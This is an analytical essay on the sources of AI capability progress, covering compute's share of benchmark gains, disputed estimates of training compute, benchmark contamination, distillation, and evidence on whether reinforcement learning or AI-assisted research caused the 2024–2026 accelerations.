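Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores and 47% remains unexplained. For frontier models, however, Mertens and colleagues summarise compute's share of performance as 80–90%. They attribute to compute 77% of the performance of Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had the best score (30.2%) in the first period, October 2022 to September 2023, and 88% of the performance of GPT-4.5, which had the best score (84.6%) in the last, July 2024 to March 2025.

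The coefficient shows where such a high share comes from. By their figures, compute grew about 5,000-fold between the two models, while methods shared across the field became 7.5 times as efficient:

0.79 × log₁₀ 5,000 = 0.79 × 3.70 ≈ 2.9

0.79 × log₁₀ 7.5 = 0.79 × 0.875 ≈ 0.7

Growth in compute alone would have raised the score from Llama 2 70B's 30% to about 89%, and the shared gain alone would have raised it to about 46%. Compute therefore accounts for more than the entire observed rise of 2.5 log-odds. The developer term adds another 0.3 log-odds, and the model term subtracts 1.3.

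Efficiency varied much more below the frontier. Microsoft's models used compute about 61 times as efficiently as small developers' models, while DeepSeek's used it 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers' models. Even after controlling for developer and period, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Some of this spread may come from fine-tuning. A base model and its fine-tuned version are counted as using nearly the same compute, so any difference in their scores looks like a difference in efficiency.

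Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems. Compute's share at the frontier was still about three quarters, but the shared gain rose to 11-fold and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles rose to 186-fold. Changing the shape of the curve or how the equation handles time made little difference.

The choice of models made a larger difference. With only the 122 models from major developers included, the coefficients imply a shared gain of 2.2-fold. With only the 61 of these that used the most compute, the implied gain is 51-fold, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.47 log-odds instead of 0.79. At that rate, even a 5,000-fold increase in compute would explain only about two thirds of the rise from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5.

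### Did GPT-4.5 use 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP?

Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, so training took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. A 5,000-fold increase would put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. OpenAI has never published a figure, but several independent estimates are far lower.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, training used between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To reach 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, even 100,000 chips running for 165 days would each have had to sustain 2.8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which exceeds an H100's peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ in 8-bit arithmetic.

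The cost is just as implausible. At $2 per chip-hour and the usual efficiency, 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about $5.6 billion, more than the $5 billion that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on all research and development compute in 2024. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You says a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips, so a run four times as large would need at least 800,000 over the same period.

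Epoch AI's list of large models puts GPT-4.5's training compute at only 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch apparently inferred this from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so the hardware estimate is probably more accurate.

For closed models, Mertens and colleagues used estimates from analyst Alan D. Thompson's site LifeArchitect.ai (2026), which they acknowledge are very uncertain. Thompson bases his estimates on prices, available chips, private information and jumps in scores on benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro. The regression is therefore partly circular, because it explains scores using compute figures that were partly inferred from scores. Thompson also starts his token counts from a ratio of tokens to parameters, so doubling the assumed parameters can double the tokens and quadruple the compute estimate.

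His estimates are sometimes accurate. He put Grok 3 at about 3 trillion parameters months before xAI's chief executive gave the same number. But that figure counts all the parameters, while the formula uses only the active ones.

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting all the parameters gives 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the 10^25.8 that Mertens and colleagues list. Counting only the active ones gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, or 18 times less. If GPT-4.5 is also a mixture of experts, mistakenly counting all its parameters could explain much of its excess.

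The regression suggests that GPT-4.5's training compute estimate may be too high. An overestimate would make the compute term too large, and a negative model term would have to offset it. GPT-4.5's model term is −1.3, which is consistent with an overestimate of about 44-fold and a true figure near 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The regression can't distinguish an overestimate from a model that used its compute inefficiently, but the result agrees with the lower estimates.

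### The calculation with other compute figures

Llama 2 70B wasn't the frontier model of its period either, since OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. In the table, the coefficient stays at 0.79, while the starting model and GPT-4.5's compute change.

| Starting model | Compute of GPT-4.5 (FLOP) | Growth | Log-odds from compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 4 × 10²⁷ | 5,000 | 2.9 |
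| Llama 2 70B | 5.7 × 10²⁶ | 680 | 2.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 140 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 76 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4 | 5.7 × 10²⁶ | 27 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 6 | 0.6 |

Starting from Llama 2 70B, compute still explains 60% to 90% of the 2.5 log-odds rise. Starting from GPT-4, it contributes between 0.6 and 1.1, about the same as the 0.7 from shared methods or somewhat more. These figures are rough because correcting the compute estimates would also change the coefficient.

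Mertens and colleagues did repeat the analysis without the 16 models whose figures came from LifeArchitect.ai, and compute remained the largest factor. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, with 73.2%. They credit compute with 1.5 log-odds of its gain over Llama 2 70B. With only the active parameters counted, its compute grew just 4-fold, which is worth about 0.5 of a total rise of 1.8. The check therefore depends on the same questionable way of counting. (The published table gives the total as 2.5, but the two scores imply 1.8.)

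The analysis also excludes reasoning models, which raised scores more than any other change after 2024, because the data don't include the compute they use while answering. The formula 6 × N × D also leaves out reinforcement learning. When Mertens and colleagues added ten reasoning models, including o1, they found that frontier progress depended less on compute. The data end in March 2025, well before Anthropic released a series of stronger Claude models that mostly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

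Larger training runs were probably the biggest single factor in the improvement of open and closed models between 2022 and early 2025, if the starting point is Llama 2 70B. Putting their share at 80–90% is too precise for public data and probably too high.

### Unpublished sizes and misleading names

More careful statistical analysis can't replace figures that developers don't publish. Epoch AI counted 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by about mid-2025, but considered its compute estimates precise for only nine, none of them from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

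Estimates of a model's size from its behaviour have wide errors. Thompson describes a method from Bojie Li of Pine AI, who asks models obscure factual questions and compares their scores with those of 89 open models of known size. His estimate for GPT-4o is about 720 billion parameters, with a 90% interval from 241 billion to 2.1 trillion, and for o1 about 3.5 trillion. Yet the two models have the same loss on OpenAI's code and probably share a base model. Reasoning may have helped o1 recall facts, in which case the method would overestimate the size of reasoning models in general.

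A model's name doesn't reliably show what has changed. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each whole-number version, but it didn't do so for GPT-5. GPT-4.5 was probably an earlier attempt at a model called GPT-5. xAI, by contrast, gave Grok 4 a new whole number even though it has the same 3-trillion-parameter base as Grok 3.

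An analyst who treats every new model name as a new pretraining run will credit pretraining with gains from RL. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning methods let a developer match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of improved post-training match the performance of $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training. A regression on pretraining compute alone would show a tenfold efficiency gain but not that post-training caused it.

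### Training for the test

Scores can also rise because developers train for the benchmark. For example, they might add multiple-choice questions on academic subjects to the training data, without including any actual test questions. This raises the model's MMLU score more than its general ability.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) measured this effect in open base models. At equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones on MMLU and the school mathematics test GSM8K. After the researchers fine-tuned all the models on the same practice material for each test, the newer models' advantage almost disappeared.

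This casts doubt on some of the shared progress that Mertens and colleagues found. Their period term rises by 0.70 from the first period to the second, which began in October 2023, and then stays level at 0.69. So the entire 7.5-fold gain appears around the date after which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found better-prepared models. MMLU-Pro uses the same kind of question as MMLU, so some of the gain may well come from practice with such questions. But the two studies used different models, and the matching dates don't prove a common cause.

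Contamination is more serious, because the test questions end up in the training data. Suppose a model would otherwise answer half the questions correctly but has memorised the answers to 10% of them. It scores 55% instead of 50%, a rise of 0.20 log-odds. In Mertens and colleagues' equation, 1.8 times more compute would produce the same rise. Frontier developers don't release their training text, so outsiders can't search it for test questions, but they can write new questions of similar difficulty and check whether the score falls. The new set may be easier or harder by accident.

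Epoch AI thinks training for benchmarks makes software progress look only a little faster than it is, because some of what models learn carries over to other tasks. It says it can't quantify the effect. Differences in effort settings and harnesses also add error to any comparison of published scores.

### Compute hidden in a teacher model

Distillation also hides the source of a gain, because the student's total rarely includes the compute used to train the teacher. Mertens and colleagues tracked the smallest model from a major developer that could score 15% on MMLU-Pro. The required compute fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

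Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining what remained on 94 billion tokens, with the larger model as teacher. The figure of 10^21.4 FLOP covers only the retraining. Nvidia had already trained the larger model on 8 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly 300 times as much. The method is still an efficient way to get a second, smaller model for a developer that already has the larger one. But a developer starting from nothing would have needed more compute than Flan-UL2 took, so Minitron used 50 times less than Flan-UL2 only if the larger model's training is left out.

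In that case, Nvidia published the details. Closed developers seldom do, so outsiders have to guess. Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. If so, some of the gain attributed to RL came from OpenAI's largest pretraining run. Anthropic's chief executive has said that the company trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet without involving a larger or more expensive model. That rules out one possible explanation for the model's performance, though it doesn't tell outsiders how Anthropic trained it.

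### What developers could publish

Better figures would also help to answer whether AI systems could keep accelerating AI research without more chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this question. The model's result depends most on how fast efficiency improves, and existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. Knowing the rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty in the model, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

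Each factor would need its own kind of evidence.

| Factor | What would identify its contribution |
|---|---|
| Pretraining scale | Active parameters, tokens and FLOP, and whether the base model is new |
| Architecture and optimizer | Old and new recipes trained on the same data with the same compute |
| Training data | The same recipe trained on the old and new data |
| Reinforcement learning | RL compute, and scores before and after RL for both the old and new base |
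| Inference-time compute | Scores for both models at several equal token budgets |
| Distillation and synthetic data | The teacher model, its compute and the share of generated text |
| Training for benchmarks | Scores on new questions, and after equal practice for every model |

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks developers in particular how well the new recipe performs at the old model's compute. In his made-up example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 recipe would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new recipe seems 3.3 times as efficient. The company then trains a smaller model with the 2026 recipe and 10²⁵ FLOP. The old recipe would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it, so the new recipe is 2.5 times as efficient at that scale. The difference between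 3.3 and 2.5 comes from using the new recipe at a larger scale.

At $2 per chip-hour, the extra run would cost about $14 million. Developers probably have much of this evidence already, because they test new recipes on smaller models before committing to a large run. They could publish the ratio without describing the architecture or data behind it.

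## What the timing of speed-ups says about their cause

Developers have published little of this evidence, so people often argue from timing instead. If models began to improve faster soon after developers adopted a new method, the method may be the reason. But it is hard to date a speed-up precisely, and developers often adopt several methods at about the same time.

### Detecting a change of slope

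The simplest test compares one straight line with two lines that meet:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − t₀)

Here t is the release date, t₀ is the date of the bend and c is the change in slope after it. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two lines of this kind to OpenAI's loss to find its steep fall in 2026. The bent line has two extra numbers to adjust, t₀ and c, so it always fits past data at least as well as the straight one, and a better fit alone is only weak evidence that the trend changed.

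Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a stricter test. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the scores up to a cutoff date, used each curve to predict the next six months of scores, then moved the cutoff forward and repeated this. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It also left out individual models to see whether a different curve would predict best, and prepared one version of the data so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

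Even when a bend is real, the fit can misdate it. Suppose scores rise by 8 points a year, jump by 3 points when a new method arrives, and then rise by 15 points a year. Two lines that have to meet can't show the jump. If they match the two slopes, they cross 3/(15 − 8) of a year, or about five months, before the method arrived.

### The 2024 acceleration

Those slopes are close to the real ones. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) sped up by 90% in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by only 40%, in October 2024.

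OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the bend in ECI. Reasoning models could still have caused the bend, because they probably also brought a jump in scores that made it look earlier than it was. The best score rose by 10 points in the seven months from Gemini 1.5 Pro to the full o1, and the next 12 points took eleven months.

In Epoch AI's larger comparison, three of four metrics accelerated: ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted these three best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted each metric well, and if progress sped up gradually, there is no particular date to match with a cause.

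The fourth metric, based on the unusual machine-learning problems of WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that Epoch AI thinks developers have not focused on in reinforcement learning (RL). Since RL should help most on tasks like those in training, this is evidence that RL caused the acceleration in the other metrics. The evidence is mild because WeirdML has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, too few to detect an acceleration reliably.

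Timing also can't separate the effect of RL from the effects of the changes that came with it. Within a few months, developers scaled up RL, trained models to write out their reasoning and let them use much more inference-time compute.

### Could the tests have produced the bend?

The similar bends in ECI and the time horizon are only partly independent evidence of a speed-up, because both measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. People also design new benchmarks to distinguish between current models, so the tests change along with the models.

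The formula behind ECI could also introduce error, because it assumes that every benchmark's scores follow the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. If ability improved steadily, but scores on the benchmarks that came into use in 2024 rose faster in the middle of their range than the formula allows, the index would show an acceleration that came entirely from the tests. METR's longer tasks could have the same property, in which case both measures would show an acceleration at the same time.

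A flaw in the tests is hard to rule out as the cause of the speed-up using only the combined trend. Separate trends for each developer make it easier to check. OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models had similar scores in mid-2024, so a flaw in the tests should have changed both companies' trends at about the same time.

### One company at a time

The blogger nostalgebraist made this comparison in a November 2026 comment on the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). The slope of OpenAI's trend roughly doubled in 2024, and its models then held most of the records, so the frontier's trend became OpenAI's. Anthropic's trend did not speed up that year. Its slope roughly doubled in late 2025, after which Anthropic caught up and began to set the records.

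Rates calculated from pairs of Epoch AI's published scores show a similar pattern.

| Developer | First model | Last model | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5, March 2022 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 4.5 |
| OpenAI | o1, December 2024 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 14 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2, July 2023 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 12 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 23 |

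OpenAI's rate tripled here instead of doubling, but the early rate is very uncertain because Epoch AI's interval for GPT-3.5's score runs from 104 to 122. If the true score were 110 instead of 118.6, the early rate would be 8.5 points a year.

nostalgebraist argues that a single cause explains both bends: large-scale RL for reasoning, which reached Anthropic later than OpenAI. If RL had doubled the pace in 2024 and something new had doubled it again in late 2025, the frontier would now be moving four times as fast as it did originally. It isn't, at least on the public index. From Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to Fable 5 in June 2026, the best score rose at about 17 points a year, close to the earlier 15 and far from 30.

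The different dates are also evidence against a flaw in the tests as the cause of the speed-ups, though not against every kind of measurement error. If OpenAI was the first to train heavily on tasks like those in the benchmarks, its scores would have started rising faster before other labs' scores did, even if its models' general ability had not.

Anthropic had a reasoning model well before late 2025, which is the weak point in nostalgebraist's account. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 7.5 points above its predecessor, but Anthropic's best score rose by less than 5 points over the next seven months. Starting RL therefore wasn't enough to change the slope, so the account depends on when Anthropic scaled RL up. Some outsiders think Anthropic lacked suitable chip systems for scaling it up until Opus 4.5, in November 2025. That would fit the account well, but outsiders can't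 check it because Anthropic hasn't published how much compute it used for RL.

### METR's evidence from inside Anthropic

The main rival explanation is that AI systems now make AI research faster. Nobody credits them with the 2024 speed-up, because coding agents were too weak then. Coding agents were much better by late 2025, so the timing of Anthropic's speed-up fits this explanation too.

METR investigated Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

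The main public evidence of a speed-up is Anthropic's own index, AECI, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. That could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

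Part of the rise may be a single jump in April 2026, when Anthropic introduced the larger Mythos models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a jump at Mythos with no change in slope could fit the public models alone, but says the unreleased models rule that out. He says including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. Unlike a steeper slope, which could continue, a jump from a bigger model would not repeat every year.

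METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it thinks other factors influenced its start in late 2025. METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist about the start but disagrees about what has kept the pace up since. If METR is right, AI assistance grew at about the time the first causes faded. That is possible, since returns to RL diminish steeply, but a single lasting cause would be a simpler explanation.

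*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. This doesn't rule out RL as the cause, because Anthropic could have moved compute from pretraining to RL without using more in total.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't weigh most of METR's case. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The 80% figure is therefore METR's judgement, based on far more evidence than the public has seen, and METR calls it substantially uncertain.

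Figures on how much researchers use AI are easier to find but are weak evidence of the pace of progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. According to *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), OpenAI researchers' use of coding tools grew by about 900% after July 2026, while the number of experiments per researcher nearly levelled off. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's conclusion, because OpenAI's models are nearly as good as Anthropic's and should help its researchers about as much. However, the number of experiments might have levelled off because better tools helped researchers avoid wasted ones, or because researchers lacked the chips to run more.

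### Google DeepMind's account

Google DeepMind provides a third case, with less evidence behind it.

In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities and credited it with the faster release schedule (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The term means that AI systems help to design, train and debug their successors.

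AI can be a major factor in progress without making it faster. New improvements usually get harder to find, so AI might do a large share of the research and only keep progress at its old rate. More frequent releases don't prove that progress has sped up, because a company can spread the same improvement over more models.

### How AI assistance reaches the model

An AI research assistant can improve a new model only by changing how the developer trains or runs it, for example by finding a better optimizer, writing a better data filter or building more RL environments. If agents build 1,000 good RL environments and training on them adds 5 points, RL produced the 5 points, and the agents made the environments available this year instead of, say, next year. AI assistance therefore makes the other factors improve faster, and counting it as a separate factor would count the same gain twice.

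This also means that research must speed up by much more than the models do. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as training compute multiplied by compute-efficiency gains. If training compute supplies a share s of normal progress and doesn't speed up, doubling the total pace requires efficiency to improve faster by a factor of

(2 − s) / (1 − s)

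This gives 2.5 if s is a third and 3 if it is a half. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, efficiency progress grows with the square root of labour, so multiplying it by 2 to 3 requires 4 to 9 times as much effective labour. Cotra thinks the figure may now be about 10, because further improvements take more work to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

Tadepalli objects that a company with faster researchers would also buy more compute for their experiments. Allowing for this, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. AI could still have set off the acceleration, since Anthropic might not have wanted the extra compute without it. The gain needed both AI and compute, so AI's share depends on how one divides the credit, as with RL and a larger base model.

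RL can also speed up progress without any increase in research effort. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) distinguishes the amount of research from the capability each unit of research produces, and thinks RL raised the capability per unit for a while. The better models can then do more research. Large-scale RL could therefore have started Anthropic's acceleration and produced the agents that sustain it.

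### Which observations would separate the explanations

OpenAI's trend is the best available test of the two explanations. OpenAI already had its RL speed-up in 2024, so by nostalgebraist's account its slope should now stay about the same. If AI assistance doubles the pace of progress wherever good research agents are available, the slope should steepen again.

So far there is no clear second speed-up. OpenAI's best ECI score rose by 13 points in the year to December 2025, then at about 18 points a year until April 2026. Each score has an error of 2 to 3 points, so four months is too short to tell those rates apart. On Anthropic's index, OpenAI's models gained 27 points in the nineteen months from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, or about 17 a year. This favours nostalgebraist's explanation, although an average over nineteen months could hide a recent acceleration.

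Loss provides a second test because, as Kaplan points out, RL doesn't affect it. RL should raise capability scores without changing the trend in loss, while AI-assisted research should speed up progress on both. Anthropic's scores began rising faster in late 2025, but its loss began to fall about twice as fast only after April 2026. That order is consistent with RL starting the acceleration and faster research of every kind adding to it later. The rates are rough, though, and the larger Mythos models complicate the comparison.

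The explanations also predict different futures. Developers can raise RL compute faster than total compute only until RL takes up most of the total, and progress from that source should then slow. The gains from AI assistance could instead compound, as each model speeds up work on the next. Kinniment and colleagues put the current doubling time of METR's time horizons at about 3.6 months. If the doubling time keeps shrinking after RL's share of compute has levelled off, that would favour AI assistance, while a lengthening doubling time would favour the RL explanation. Compute prices are less direct evidence. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd expects them to rise if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips, but they also rise when customers want more AI.

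Developers could get more direct answers from experiments. To measure the effect of RL, Anthropic could train a 2026 base model with only as much RL compute as it used in 2025 and see how much of the gain disappears. To measure the effect of AI assistance, it could randomly assign some research projects to use only year-old agents, give every project the same compute, and compare how many improvements still work when tested at larger scale.
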